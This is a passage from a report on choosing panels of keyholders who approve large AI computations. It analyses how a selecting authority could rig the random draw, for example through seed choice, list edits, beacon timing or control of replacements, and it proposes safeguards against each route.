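Quotas would not stop this kind of search, and the authority could try many more than ten thousand panels, because MaxEntropy can generate far more than that for most real lotteries. With a million tries on the pool of 100, the authority would almost certainly find a panel with at least 12 compliant members, two more than it needs. It would have to know, or be able to guess reasonably well, which volunteers are compliant, and a file of their opinions about AI would help.

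Publishing the seed does not prevent any of this if the authority chose the seed. Suppose the authority releases the pool, the software and the seed 4817. Anyone can run the program and confirm that 4817 produces the same 15 names, but they cannot tell whether it was the first seed the authority tried or the one it liked best out of 1,000.

A seed with an innocent explanation, such as the date of the draw, is only a little better. The authority could write the date in many ways, or it could use the number of the law that created the panel or the census population instead. An authority that restricted itself to 20 seeds it could defend in public would still have a 7% chance of control, about 19 times the chance in an honest draw.

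The IETF's order of steps gives the authority only one try. The list, the algorithm and the choice of lotteries are all public before the lottery numbers are drawn, so the numbers determine a single panel, which the authority cannot predict. Its chance of control is therefore *p*, the same 0.4% as in an honest draw of slips, even if it knows exactly who is compliant and has unlimited computing power. But if the authority can find a reason to annul the draw and name new lotteries, it gets another try.

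### The list has to be final before the number exists

A seed that is known before the list of volunteers is final is nearly as bad as one the authority chooses. Suppose the lottery results are already known, but the authority has yet to rule on ten volunteers whose eligibility is in doubt. It can include or exclude each of them, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists. Removing one name changes the length of the list, and therefore the remainders, so it may change every seat. The authority could therefore choose among as many as 1,024 panels.

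Eastlake's rules prevent this by keeping doubtful volunteers on the list and never renumbering it. If the draw picks someone who turns out to be ineligible, the chair skips that person and continues with the next hash. Each dispute can then affect at most one seat. In a pool of 100 with ten doubtful volunteers, a draw for 15 seats would pick 1.5 of them on average, so the authority's rulings would affect about one or two seats. That is still a reason to have someone other than the authority make the rulings, since control of the panel may depend on one seat.

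The rules are equally strict with anyone missing from the list. A volunteer who complains after the deadline automatically loses the dispute, and Eastlake's 2024 draft revision of *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* applies this even when the delay is not the volunteer's fault. This is harsh on the individual, but allowing exceptions would require someone to decide which cases deserve one, possibly after seeing the lottery results.

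In 2025, the IETF's NomCom chair named the lotteries before volunteering closed, but readers of the mailing lists objected to their dates. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) records that the chair then rescheduled so that all four draws fell after 7 July, the last day for contesting the list of volunteers. If every lottery had finished before that deadline, anyone with the software could have worked out how a successful challenge would change the committee before deciding whether to make one. Early results from some of the lotteries would have done little harm as long as one strong source of randomness was still to come.

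The margin was narrower in 2026, when the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) announced the lotteries on 8 July, the same day as the final list and the first of the four draws. The other three draws followed on 10 and 11 July, so no one could have calculated the result when the announcement went out. A keyholder selection could easily allow several days before the first draw, which would give outsiders time to save their own copies of the list.

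### One way to write the numbers down

Even when the random numbers are public, an authority can try out different panels if the rules do not specify how to use the numbers. Newspapers sometimes print lottery results in the order of the draw and sometimes in numerical order. Each order gives a different line of text, and therefore a different hash and a different panel. Six numbers have 720 possible orders, and an authority free to choose among them all would have a 93% chance of finding a controlling panel. It could plausibly defend only two or three of those orders, and Eastlake's sorting rule removes even that choice.

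Bonus balls raise a similar problem. In 2026 the IETF treated the six Powerball numbers as one source, so the chair sorted the red ball in with the rest and wrote `12.18.29.37.43.55./`. In his 2024 example, Eastlake enters a bonus number as a separate source. Applied to Powerball, that method would have produced `12.29.37.43.55./18./` and selected an unrelated committee. Either convention works if the announcement makes clear which one applies.

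Financial data caused the IETF more trouble than lotteries did. Eastlake mentions trading suspensions, mergers, share splits, and exchanges that switch from reporting volumes in thousands to hundreds. When an ambiguity appears afterwards, he says, it is generally too late to name new sources, and about all the administrator can do is make a reasonable choice and rely on people's confidence in their good faith. That is tolerable for a committee of volunteers, but a keyholder scheme exists because people do not want to rely on anyone's good faith. Its rules should therefore name in advance the fallback to use if a result is cancelled, delayed or corrected.

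### Which sources are acceptable

Eastlake's 2004 text rules out any source that a reasonable person would believe the IETF could influence, such as attendance figures for its own meetings. The later draft extends this to anything under the influence of whoever runs the selection, which makes the rule usable by other organisations. The other changes are smaller:

| | 2004 | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
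| Forbidden sources | Anything the IETF may influence | Anything the administrator may influence |
| Number of sources | Three or four, "ten is too many" | Three or four, more than five not recommended |
| Stock prices and volumes | A poor source | Individual ones a poor source |
| Strong final source | "Important" | "Desirable" and recommended |
| Hash function | MD5 | HMAC-SHA-256 |
| Stated aim | Anyone can verify that the choice is unbiased | The method promotes public confidence that it is |

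The draft was due to expire in December 2024, and the 2026 chair still followed the 2004 version, which uses MD5. Cryptographers have long known how to construct two texts with the same MD5 hash, but that is little use to someone who cannot choose the lottery numbers. A new scheme should still use the newer function, at least to avoid having to explain why this weakness matters little here.

The broader rule against influence is harder to satisfy in a keyholder draw. Mansfield (2018), in *Randomness sources for the IETF 2018-2019 Nomcom Selection*, named Powerball and the last eight digits of US national debt figures. This was reasonable because the IETF has no say over the national debt. But if the US government ran a keyholder draw with the same sources, its own treasury would publish part of the seed. The debt is given to the cent, so the last eight digits cover everything below a million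 dollars, and an official could in principle set them all by moving less than that amount in or out on the right day. A government's own lottery is open to the same suspicion. The foreign lotteries that the IETF used in 2025 and 2026 would be much better.

The last source to report matters most, because someone who can fix it already knows the other numbers and can calculate which result they need. Fixing an earlier lottery gains them nothing, since the later numbers are still unknown and will scramble the hash. If the final source is weak, even slight influence over it is enough. A person who could decide the winner of a 12-horse race would have 12 panels to choose from, and about a 4% chance that at least one was controlling.

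Eastlake recommends using a major government lottery as the final source of randomness, and argues that anybody who rigged one would almost certainly be after the prize money, not seats on an IETF committee. That argument is weaker for keyholders, since control over the largest AI computations could be worth more than any jackpot. The final source should therefore be a lottery that the selecting authority, the AI companies and the host government would all find hard to tamper with. Some services publish random numbers for uses like this, and one of them could be the final source instead.

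Adding lotteries does not help beyond a point. Each one is another event that somebody may postpone or misreport, and the authority must then decide what to do. *Simple Random Candidate Selection* (Hoffman, 2023) instead proposes a method that needs only one unpredictable value. On an IETF mailing list, a participant objected that a single share price would have too few plausible values. Hoffman replied that the proposed source combined the values of 100 stocks. This makes guessing much harder, but any of the 100 companies might merge or suspend trading before the day of the draw.

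### How much randomness the draw needs

The objection about plausible values matters because an authority can exploit a source with few possible results even if it cannot influence which one comes up. Suppose the seed is a three-digit lottery number. With *p* = 0.0037, an average of three or four of the 1,000 possible results would produce a controlling panel. But the authority may be able to choose the order of the list. If it tests a million orders before publishing one, it will probably find one in which 16 results give it control. This raises its chance from 0.4% to 1.6%, and outside observers would see nothing wrong with the procedure.

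Powerball makes this search pointless. It draws five numbers from 1 to 69 and one from 1 to 26, which gives 292 million possible results. For any order the authority chose, about a million of these would produce a controlling panel. Testing a million orders would add only about 0.002 percentage points to its original 0.4% chance. A rule that the list must be alphabetical, or in order of a hash of each name, would remove even that small gain.

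Eastlake measures the requirement in bits, where each additional bit doubles the number of possible results. A source with *b* bits has 2^*b* results. Giving every possible panel a chance requires

$$b \ge \log_2 \frac{P!}{N!\,(P-N)!}$$

where *P* is the size of the pool and *N* the number of seats. For 15 keyholders from a pool of 100, this is about 58 bits. One Powerball draw provides 28, so most of the possible panels could never come up, and even two draws fall slightly short.

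In practice, fewer bits are enough. In the 2024 draft, Eastlake estimates how unequal people's chances would be when ten are picked from 200 using a source with a limited number of results. With 10 bits, or 1,024 results, a person's chance of selection would typically differ from the average by 43%, which is plainly unfair. With 20 bits the figure is 1.4%, and with 40 bits it is 0.001%. Two large lotteries would therefore be enough for a fair keyholder draw, and adding a third would make it possible to draw every possible panel.

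### A secret number from the authority

The 2024 draft does allow the administrator to contribute a secret number for drawing replacements when selected people decline, so that nobody can tell in advance who would take a declined seat. The administrator picks the number before naming the lotteries, then publishes a hash of it along with the lotteries' names. The hash prevents the administrator from changing the number later, but doesn't reveal it. Once the administrator discloses the number, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash.

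This secret differs from the seed that the authority chose for itself because the software combines it with lottery results that do not exist when the administrator commits to it. The administrator can try as many secrets as they like but cannot tell which of them is useful. If they could pick or swap the secret after the lottery draws, they would have complete control.

Keyholder panels could use the same kind of commitment to deal with bribery before the draw, a problem that the IETF doesn't have. The IETF publishes its volunteers' names, employers and positions on the list. btw.media's *the nomcom lottery and the insider pool* points out that the 2025 announcement listed all 192 volunteers in the exact order the draw would use, and praises the IETF for letting outsiders reproduce its lottery when many institutions don't. Publishing such a list for a keyholder scheme would give a briber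 the names of 100 people, each with a 15% chance of being chosen, several days before the draw.

The authority could instead publish a hash of the complete list, privately tell each volunteer their number, and let auditors see the names. It would then draw numbers in public. Volunteers could check their own results, and the auditors could confirm that the list still matched its hash. The public would have to trust the auditors about everyone else, which is a drawback compared with the IETF's procedure. But hiding the pool requires far less trust than letting the authority pick the seed, because auditors can check a list but not how many seeds someone tried.

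Eastlake suggests allowing about a week for people to repeat the calculation and complain. IETF committees work for months, so they can wait that long. A keyholder panel should wait too, and no member's key should unlock anything until the deadline has passed. Otherwise, the panel could approve a computation before anyone discovers a mistake in the draw.

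## Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times for anyone to use. An authority that takes its seed from a beacon doesn't have to decide how to order lottery balls or treat a bonus number, because each value arrives in a standard format with its own time or round number. But the authority and the public depend on whoever runs the beacon.

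Blockchains already use beacons continuously to decide which participant adds the next block of data. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* suggests civic uses, such as picking officials for financial audits and assigning judges to court cases, but does not report that anyone has adopted them.

A beacon that helps choose keyholders has to meet four conditions. Nobody should be able to predict the values it publishes, since an authority that knew a value in advance could adjust the list of volunteers to influence who is chosen. Nobody should be able to influence the values. Each value should appear on time, because a delay forces someone to decide whether to wait or use another source. And anyone should be able to check later which value the beacon published at a given time. The main designs all make this check fairly easy, but they differ in how many people would have to cheat to predict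 or influence a value.

### One operator: the NIST beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a prototype beacon in 2013 and upgraded it in 2018. NIST posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. A keyholder draw needs about 58 bits, so one 512-bit value is enough.

*A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão et al., 2019) specifies how an operator should make each value, called a pulse. The operator's software mixes the output of at least two random number generators, adds the time and other data, and has a separate device sign the result. The published number is a hash of everything in the pulse, including the signature. Each pulse also contains the published number from the previous pulse. If NIST altered an old value, the later pulses would no longer match, and anyone who had saved one of them could prove it. Built-in shortcuts connect two pulses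 50 years apart through fewer than 200 others, so nobody has to check every minute in between.

The chain protects old values but cannot show that a new one was random. Kelsey and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could replace the random input with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, encrypted with a secret key. The results would look random to anyone without the key, but an accomplice who had it could work out the input to every future pulse.

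The operator could also influence the published number by trying many inputs and keeping the best. Kelsey and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the beacon's software but has to request each signature from an honest device. If that device could sign about a million times a minute, the attacker could force a result that normally turns up once in a million pulses. Getting a controlling panel of keyholders would take far fewer tries, since one turns up about once in 270 honest draws. Slowing the device would help. So would regularly adding an outside value that nobody could have known earlier, which limits how far ahead the operator can calculate. The public would still have to rely on NIST to do both.

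NIST's beacon is therefore a poor sole source for a draw that the US government runs, for the same reason as the national debt figures. It would be more suitable for another government's draw. The specification was also still in development in January 2025, after NIST published Kelsey and colleagues' draft in 2019.

### Several parties: commit and reveal

A lottery can avoid depending on one operator by combining numbers from several parties. Each party first commits to a number by publishing its hash, and nobody reveals a number until everyone has committed. If the parties instead announced their numbers in turn, the last one could choose a number to produce the total it wanted. If even one party chose its number at random and kept it secret, nobody can know the result when they commit.

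But a party can still refuse to reveal. Suppose there are ten possible panels, numbered 0 to 9, and the last digit of the total decides which one wins. The last party has committed to the number 6, and everyone else has revealed, for a total of 37 so far. If the last party reveals, the total is 43 and panel 3 wins. If it claims that its computer has crashed and the others go ahead without it, the total stays at 37 and panel 7 wins. It can therefore choose between the two panels, even though it cannot change its number.

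If the last two parties are working together and have committed to 6 and 8, they can produce totals of 37, 43, 45 or 51, and so choose among panels 7, 3, 5 and 1. Each colluding party at the end can either reveal or stay silent, so *k* of them have up to 2^*k* results to choose from. That is equivalent to testing 2^*k* seeds in private, which gives these chances of a controlling panel in the continuing example:

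| Colluding parties who reveal last | Panels to choose from | Chance of a controlling panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 3% |
| 5 | 32 | 11% |
| 8 | 256 | 61% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% |

If everyone may reveal at any time before a deadline, colluders can wait until everyone else has revealed. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes randomizing the reveal order so that nobody can plan to go last.

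The Ethereum blockchain shows how much it helps to have participants contribute to a beacon in random order. Its beacon, RANDAO, decides who gets to add blocks. Every 12 seconds, one participant has a turn to publish a block, and the participant's digital signature goes into a running random value. Only one signature is valid for each turn, so the participant can only choose whether to publish. After 32 turns, the value determines who gets the turns in a later round. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the most a participant could gain by withholding blocks. Someone with 10% of the currency participants have put up as a stake could get 10.19% of the turns, and someone with 20% could get 20.68%.

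These gains are small because even the participant with 20% would hold the last three turns less than 1% of the time. If a keyholder draw took its seed from RANDAO, that participant could raise the chance of a controlling panel from 0.37% to about 0.49% by withholding blocks in the final round. But *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) explains that the holder of the last turns could also auction the choice of whether to withhold blocks to outsiders. An attacker would therefore not have to wait for its own run of turns.

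Another possible remedy is to penalise anyone who refuses to reveal. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes schemes in which they forfeit a deposit. For Ethereum, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) finds that penalties for missing the last turns can make honest behaviour the best strategy again, and that the temptation to cheat depends on the rewards at stake. Keyholders would have to deposit more than control over the largest AI computations is worth, and few honest parties could afford that.

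### A threshold of operators: drand

With drand, no single operator can change the result by staying silent. Its operators use threshold signing to sign each round's number, and in some versions they also sign the previous round's signature. Cloudflare, a founding member, explains that once enough operators have published partial signatures, anyone can combine them into a full signature that gives the round's random value. Only one full signature is valid for each round, so the result is the same whichever operators contribute.

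The operators belong to a coalition called the League of Entropy, whose other founding members include the University of Chile and the Swiss university EPFL. The Threshold Association, based in Zug, Switzerland, describes itself as the League's steward in *Advancing Threshold Cryptography*. The League's websites give different figures for its size: 15 organisations in drand's *Join us as a partner!* and more than 20 in the League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*.

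The threshold must be more than half of the computers, or nodes, in the network. If each of 15 organisations ran one node, the threshold would be at least eight. In 2023 Randamu, a company that works on drand, published the threshold for a network called fastnet as 11 of 21 nodes, which the League then reduced to 8 of 14.

drand's *Security Model* sets out what dishonest operators could do. If they have fewer shares than the threshold, they learn nothing about future values. If they reach the threshold, they can calculate every future value but cannot change any of them. That sounds reassuring, but prediction can be enough to capture a keyholder draw. If eight operators told the selecting authority what the chosen round would produce, and it could still reorder the list of volunteers, it could test different orders in private until one gave it control. A fixed order and independent rulings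 on disputed volunteers would make such a leak much less useful.

Operators can replace their shares through resharing, after which the old shares no longer work with the new ones. This helps against an attacker who breaks into the nodes slowly, one at a time. But the key stays the same, so anyone who has ever held enough shares from one period can keep predicting values. drand recommends resharing often, and its funding page on Karma lists a ceremony every quarter through the end of 2026.

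The network stops if enough operators go silent. An attacker who disables nearly half the nodes can also make their own partial signature the last one needed, and so see the value first and decide when to release it. In a keyholder draw, this would let a briber learn the names before anyone else, but not change them.

drand's record is good, though it has had problems. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, reported that parts of the test network had stopped for about 45 minutes, and claimed 100% uptime for the main network. A year later, a League member found a serious flaw that had been in the software since June 2024. The developers released a fix the next day. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, says an attack would have been immediately obvious, so the team knows that nobody exploited the flaw on a major installation. Even so,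 having many separate organisations is less protection than it seems if they all run the same faulty program.

Software that uses a beacon can also fail. Filecoin's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024) records that in September 2024, many computers on Filecoin, a data-storage blockchain that relies on drand, fell behind because they "failed to verify beacon". Developers had to patch Filecoin's own software. A selecting authority should therefore test its program on real drand values well before the draw.

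### Delay functions

The last party to reveal has an advantage only if it can work out the result before deciding whether to reveal. A delay function prevents this by making the result slow to calculate. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* describes a version in which the parties' numbers go into a hash calculation with very many steps. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so adding computers does not make the calculation faster.

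Suppose the calculation takes an hour, and the parties have five minutes to reveal their numbers. A party that stays silent still changes the result, but it must decide long before it can know which panel it is choosing. To cheat, it would need a machine at least 12 times as fast as the designers expected. If no such machine exists, one honest party with a secret random number is enough, even if all the others collude.

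A simple slow hash takes as long to check as to calculate. Verifiable delay functions solve this problem by producing a short proof that anyone can check quickly.

Other designs use a delay function to recover the number of a party that stays silent, so staying silent doesn't change the result. *RANDGENER* (2023) notes that the silent party can still learn the result at once, while everyone else has to wait for the slow calculation. As with drand, learning the result early would help a briber but would not change the panel.

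### The Colorado quantum beacon

The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, offers evidence that its raw numbers did not exist before an experiment produced them. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe the experiment, and Nature Asia (2025) gives 11 June 2025 as the date when *Nature* published the study. Each random value takes four steps:

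1. The university publishes the statistical test it will use and requests data from NIST.
2. NIST sends pairs of entangled photons to two stations 110 metres apart. Each station picks one of two measurement settings at random and records the result before even a light signal could bring news of the other station's choice. NIST runs about 15 million trials in a minute, publishes a hash of the data and sends the data to the university.
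3. The university tests whether the data contain enough randomness.
4. If they do, it publicly commits to using the next drand value, waits for it, and uses it to turn the data into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits.

The certificate relies on entangled photons, which produce patterns that two separate stations could not produce by following instructions agreed in advance. If those patterns appear in the data, nobody could have known all the results beforehand, not even the people who built the photon source and detectors. For each value, the chance of success multiplied by the remaining deviation from perfect randomness is at most 2^−64, or about one in 18 quintillion.

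This certificate assumes that nothing can signal faster than light, that the settings are independent of the devices, that the distances and timings are correct, and that the recording equipment is secure and reports what it measured. The last assumption matters most to outsiders. As NIST explains, such experiments give assurance to the people who run them. Someone who only downloads the data has to trust that NIST recorded real measurements.

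Dividing the work reduces the need for that trust. NIST could not dictate the final number just by faking data, because the data are fixed before the drand value exists. The three parties also record their steps in linked hash chains, so anyone who rewrote one chain would have to rewrite the others. The university could still refuse to publish a result it disliked, but the public record would then show its commitment to a drand value with no result after it.

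The beacon is less punctual than NIST's or drand's. Kavuri and colleagues report that it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts (99.7%) over its first 40 days. A value normally took about 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. The detectors' refrigerators needed about seven hours a day to recycle, one refrigerator fault took roughly 40 hours to clear, and a power outage interrupted the service in December 2023.

For a keyholder draw, dividing the work among different parties probably matters more than how the random numbers are physically generated. A large foreign lottery is already unpredictable enough, and the more likely threat is that someone leaks, withholds or replaces a number.

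### Combining beacons

Hashing together values from two beacons can protect a draw even if one operator is dishonest, as long as that operator cannot choose its value after seeing the other's. As a safeguard, each pulse in Kelsey and colleagues' format contains a commitment to a random number that the operator will reveal in the next pulse. For example, the pulses a user collects from both beacons at 12:00 fix the hidden numbers, and the pulses at 12:01 reveal them. The user then checks the numbers against the commitments and hashes everything together.

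Under their procedure, the user aborts if a pulse is missing or fails a check. In a keyholder draw, this would bring back the last revealer's advantage. A dishonest operator could wait a few seconds for the other beacon's number, work out the panel, and claim a power cut if it disliked the result. If the authority then tried again with new pulses, the operator would get another chance. Two such failures might pass as bad luck but would raise the chance of a controlling panel from 0.4% to 1.1%.

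A better rule relies on the fact that drand's operators cannot choose their value. The draw could use the NIST pulse from noon and a drand round from 1 p.m. If no valid NIST pulse has appeared by 12:30, the draw uses drand alone. NIST gains nothing by withholding its pulse, because at 12:30 it doesn't know what the result would be with or without it. If the drand round is late, everyone waits, since the delay cannot change its value.

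To control this draw, an attacker would need a threshold of drand operators to reveal the value early, and would also have to manipulate the NIST pulse or knock it offline. A third beacon would make collusion harder still, but it would add another service that could fail and more combinations of failures for the rules to cover.

### Who chooses the beacon and the round

A beacon gives little protection if the selecting authority can choose which value counts after the values are published. drand's quicknet network produces a value every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour. An authority that could pick any round from the past hour would have a 99% chance of finding one that gave it a controlling panel. With NIST's 60 pulses an hour, the chance would be 20%.

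A rule can leave this choice open without appearing to. If the draw uses "the latest drand value when the chair closes the meeting", a chair who extended the meeting by five minutes would see 100 values and could test each one on a laptop as it appeared. This would give a 31% chance of control.

Kelsey and colleagues say that users should settle everything in advance: the beacon, the exact pulse, the list to draw from, the number to select, the program, and what to do if a pulse is missing. They recommend writing all this in a statement and publishing a hash, *H*, of the program and the statement together. The seed is then

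$$Z = \text{hash}(H \,\|\, \text{beacon value})$$

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Because *H* is part of the seed, changing one name or one line of the program afterwards would produce an unrelated panel. For users who haven't published a statement beforehand, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a default time, noon UTC and preferably on the first of the month, so that they cannot shop around for a convenient minute. A keyholder draw should do both.

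The law that creates the panel could name the beacons, but a named beacon may later shut down. In July 2023, drand (2023) announced that quicknet would replace fastnet, which had launched only four months earlier, and later told fastnet's users to move by the end of October 2024. If a law had named fastnet, the network would soon have been gone, and the selecting authority would have had a legitimate reason to pick a new source.

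An independent body, such as an electoral court, should confirm the choice of beacons before the invitations go out. It should check who the operators are as well as how many there are, since a threshold of eight is weak if eight operators sell computing power to the same AI company. If a beacon closes before the draw, the same body should name a replacement and choose a future round, so that nobody knows the value when the choice is made.

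## Replacements, removals and redraws

A panel of 15 keyholders with two-year terms will not keep the same members throughout. Some people decline as soon as they hear the result of the draw. Others fall ill, move away or lose interest, and the selecting authority may want to remove a few. Whoever decides when a seat is vacant and who fills it can change the panel without altering the original draw.

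### Five removals or seventeen

Suppose an honest draw produces a panel with five compliant members, close to the average of 4.5. The authority needs ten, so if it can remove members and name their successors, it has to replace five.

If each successor instead comes at random from a pool that is 30% compliant, only three removals in ten gain the authority a signature. The expected number of removals is

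$$\frac{10 - 5}{0.3} \approx 17$$

The panel started with only ten non-compliant members, so the authority would also have to remove some of the replacements, and it could not credibly present those removals as routine turnover.

In a middle case, the draw produces 15 random alternates and the authority chooses which of them to call up. The authority then needs only five removals, as long as at least five of the alternates are compliant.

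| Who fills the seat | Chance that five removals give control |
|---|---|
| Anyone the authority names | 100% |
| The authority's choice from 15 random alternates | 48% |
| The next name in a random order, or a fresh random draw | 0.2% |

An authority that can replace three members with people of its choosing needs only seven compliant members from the original draw, rather than ten, to control the panel. If the draw is honest, this raises its chance of control from 0.4% to 13%.

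An authority with five compliant members can also block a computation by being slow to fill a vacancy. If those five refuse to sign, approval requires all ten of the others, and a vacancy among them leaves only nine. The law therefore needs a deadline for filling vacancies.

It should also state the threshold as a fixed number of votes. If the rule were "two thirds of serving members", the authority could remove eight people, replace none of them, and let its five allies outvote the other two members.

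### The next name on the list

The IETF's hash calculation produces a ranking that continues past the tenth seat, so the order of successors is already set. In 2015, one of the ten people selected could not serve. The chair announced in the IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015) that he would rerun the selection with the same algorithm and seeds and take the 11th person. He had no choice over who that would be, because the same inputs always give the same order.

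The 2022 replacement was messier. The IETF's *Next steps after objection resolution* (2022) records that one selected member replied to the chair once, then left two messages unanswered for nearly four days. The chair tried to reach the member in other ways, including a public plea on Twitter, consulted his predecessors, and moved down the list. According to Eastlake, the 11th person declined, the 12th had the same sponsor as two existing members, the 13th declined, and the 14th took the seat.

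Someone appealed, arguing that the written rules required a new selection. The IETF's *NomCom 2022-2023 Final Report* says that the appeal did not change the chair's plan, but that the dispute led someone to file a correction to the rules because they were unclear and did not match practice.

That kind of ambiguity in the rules for keyholders would help the authority. It could check the next name, then follow custom if that person was compliant or cite the text and hold a new draw if not. This would raise the chance of gaining a compliant member from each vacancy from 30% to 51% and reduce the expected number of removals from 17 to about ten.

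Eastlake points out that, with a public ranking, a selected person can hand the seat to a known successor by declining it, and that people disagree about whether this matters. It would matter for keyholders, because a briber could pay a member to resign so that someone already bribed takes the seat.

This is why Eastlake's draft uses the administrator's committed secret to reshuffle the remaining volunteers. The administrator hashes the secret repeatedly and reveals one value from the resulting chain each round, so a single commitment covers several rounds of replacements. The administrator cannot steer the reshuffle, but once the lottery results are out, only the administrator can work out who would replace whom. The administrator also decides whether a member counts as unreachable, and this knowledge could influence that decision.

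Keyholder panels could avoid both problems by using a beacon. After an outside body declares a seat vacant, a beacon value published an hour later would determine the successor, under rules fixed before the first draw. Neither the departing member nor the authority would know the successor in advance. If that is too elaborate, a fixed public order of succession is still far better than letting the authority choose.

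Quotas complicate both methods. If six seats are reserved for opponents of very large training runs and one opponent leaves, the next person chosen may be a supporter, and the opponents would lose their veto. The replacement therefore has to come from the same group, but with several quotas, there may be nobody who matches the departing member on all of them.

### Alternates chosen before anyone leaves

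Months can pass between the selection of a citizens' assembly and its first meeting, and by the time organisers learn who is missing, it is usually too late to recruit replacements. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* describes two common precautions. Some organisers select an entire duplicate panel and pay the alternates to attend the first day. Others add seats for groups whose members they expect to drop out.

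Assos, Baharav and colleagues studied dropout rates in 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, people with less permanent housing and people with the least education were more likely to leave. Panels therefore tend to lose the members the quotas were meant to include.

To choose better alternates, the team gives each panel member *i* a probability of dropping out and assumes that members drop out independently. If *K* is the original panel, *D* the set of people who leave and *A* the set of alternates, the best set is

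$$A^* = \arg\min_{A} \sum_{D \subseteq K} \Pr[D] \cdot \min_{\substack{R \subseteq A \\ |R| \le |D|}} \text{loss}\big((K \setminus D) \cup R\big)$$

*R* is the group of alternates called up once the organiser sees who has left. The loss measures how badly the repaired panel misses its quotas. In one version it is 0 if the panel meets every quota and 1 otherwise. In the other, it adds up how far the panel misses each quota, as a fraction of that quota's upper bound.

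The sum covers every possible combination of departures, and a large panel has far too many to compute. The algorithm instead simulates 300 sets of departures by tossing a weighted coin for each member, then finds the alternates that do best on average across the simulations. A 15-member panel has only 32,768 possible combinations, so a computer could include them all, which would remove one source of randomness that an authority might exploit by rerunning the program.

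The probabilities come from past assemblies, through the formula

$$\rho_i = \beta_0 \prod_{f} \beta_{f,\,f(i)}$$

where *ρᵢ* is the chance that member *i* leaves, *β*₀ is a baseline, and there is one further factor for each of the member's characteristics. Most of the 25 assemblies had recorded different characteristics, so the team could fit the formula to only seven.

The method was tested on three American assemblies. When the tests replayed the actual departures, no method did best every time, but the two that imitated simpler practice usually did worst. The full algorithm seemed best in one assembly, where its predicted dropout rates were accurate. In the other two, a version that gave everyone the same chance of leaving did better, though one of those results is weak evidence because only one member dropped out.

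The results were clearer in simulations where the algorithm knew the true probabilities. With half as many alternates as panel seats, it repaired the panels as well as an organiser who could wait for the departures and then choose from everyone left in the pool. It also worked fairly well with bad estimates. In two of the three assemblies, ignoring the estimates became the better choice only after the team added random errors of up to 40 percentage points or more.

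That tolerance depends on how the organiser measures loss. When the loss counts the size of each miss, the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the error in the probabilities, but with the pass-or-fail loss, a tiny error can ruin the result. Assos and colleagues prove this with two groups, one that never drops out and one that occasionally does. If the estimates swap the two groups' dropout rates, all the alternates come from the group that doesn't need them.

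### Predictions that choose people

Predicting dropouts is better than guessing if the organiser acts in good faith, but an authority that wants particular alternates can adjust the predictions. Suppose a panel has eight members under 50 and seven over. If the younger members are given a 25% chance of leaving and the older ones 5%, the expected losses are two younger members and 0.35 older ones, which supports choosing younger alternates. Swapping the rates changes the expected losses to 0.4 younger members and 1.75 older ones, which supports choosing older alternates. With records from only a few assemblies, the authority might find a respectable argument for either set of rates.

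The authority could also choose which past assemblies to include, or add a characteristic to the model. Organisers believe, for example, that people who live far from the venue drop out more, but the data did not record distance. Adding distance would be reasonable, but it would also change the alternates. An authority that had seen the pool could check whether it liked the new alternates before deciding whether to make the change.

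The algorithm sees only recorded characteristics, so two volunteers who share all of them would do equally well as an alternate, and someone's software has to choose between them. Assos and colleagues acknowledge that their method selects alternates without randomness, which could be unfair and could give applicants more reason to lie on the form. They suggest finding many equally good sets of alternates and drawing one at random, though sometimes there may be only one.

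A keyholder scheme should fix the model and its data before invitations go out, and use the public seed to choose among equally good sets. If there is little past data, it should assume that everyone is equally likely to leave. The American results suggest that this works nearly as well, and it keeps the authority from controlling the predictions.

### Panels that can afford to lose members

Organisers can also select a panel that will still be balanced after some members leave. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, from November 2025, improves on the earlier work by allowing for wrong predictions about who will leave and for members who leave together. It also lets the organiser limit how high or low any volunteer's chance of selection can be.

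Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth treat the problem as a game. The organiser picks a panel, and an imaginary opponent then picks the most damaging pattern of departures. The opponent can move each person's dropout probability up or down by as much as *γ*, a number that the organiser sets, but must keep the expected number of dropouts in the pool the same. The organiser wants

$$\min_{\text{panel}} \; \max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \delta}\big[\text{loss}(\text{panel} \setminus D)\big]$$

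where *δ* is the opponent's pattern. Whole people make this very hard to solve, so the algorithm starts by allowing fractions of a person. It adjusts the fractions, lets the opponent respond, and repeats this many times. A rounding step then turns the average into a real panel, so that someone included at 0.4 has a 40% chance of a seat. By keeping every fraction between, say, 0.05 and 0.4, the organiser keeps every selection probability in that range.

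On data from six Australian assemblies, the older method, when set to pick a whole panel, gave some volunteers no chance of selection and others a guaranteed place every time. The new method avoids this, but stricter limits on the selection probabilities made panels less representative after dropouts.

The new method also came closer to the intended panel size in five of the six assemblies. In one with a target of 52, it averaged 52.0 members after dropouts, against 54.5 for the old method. In the remaining assembly, which had a target of 51, it averaged 46.5, against 50.9 for the old method. As the predictions got worse, the fractional panels became more representative than the old method's, but rounding them to whole numbers of people lost some of that advantage, especially when the quotas were small or tight.

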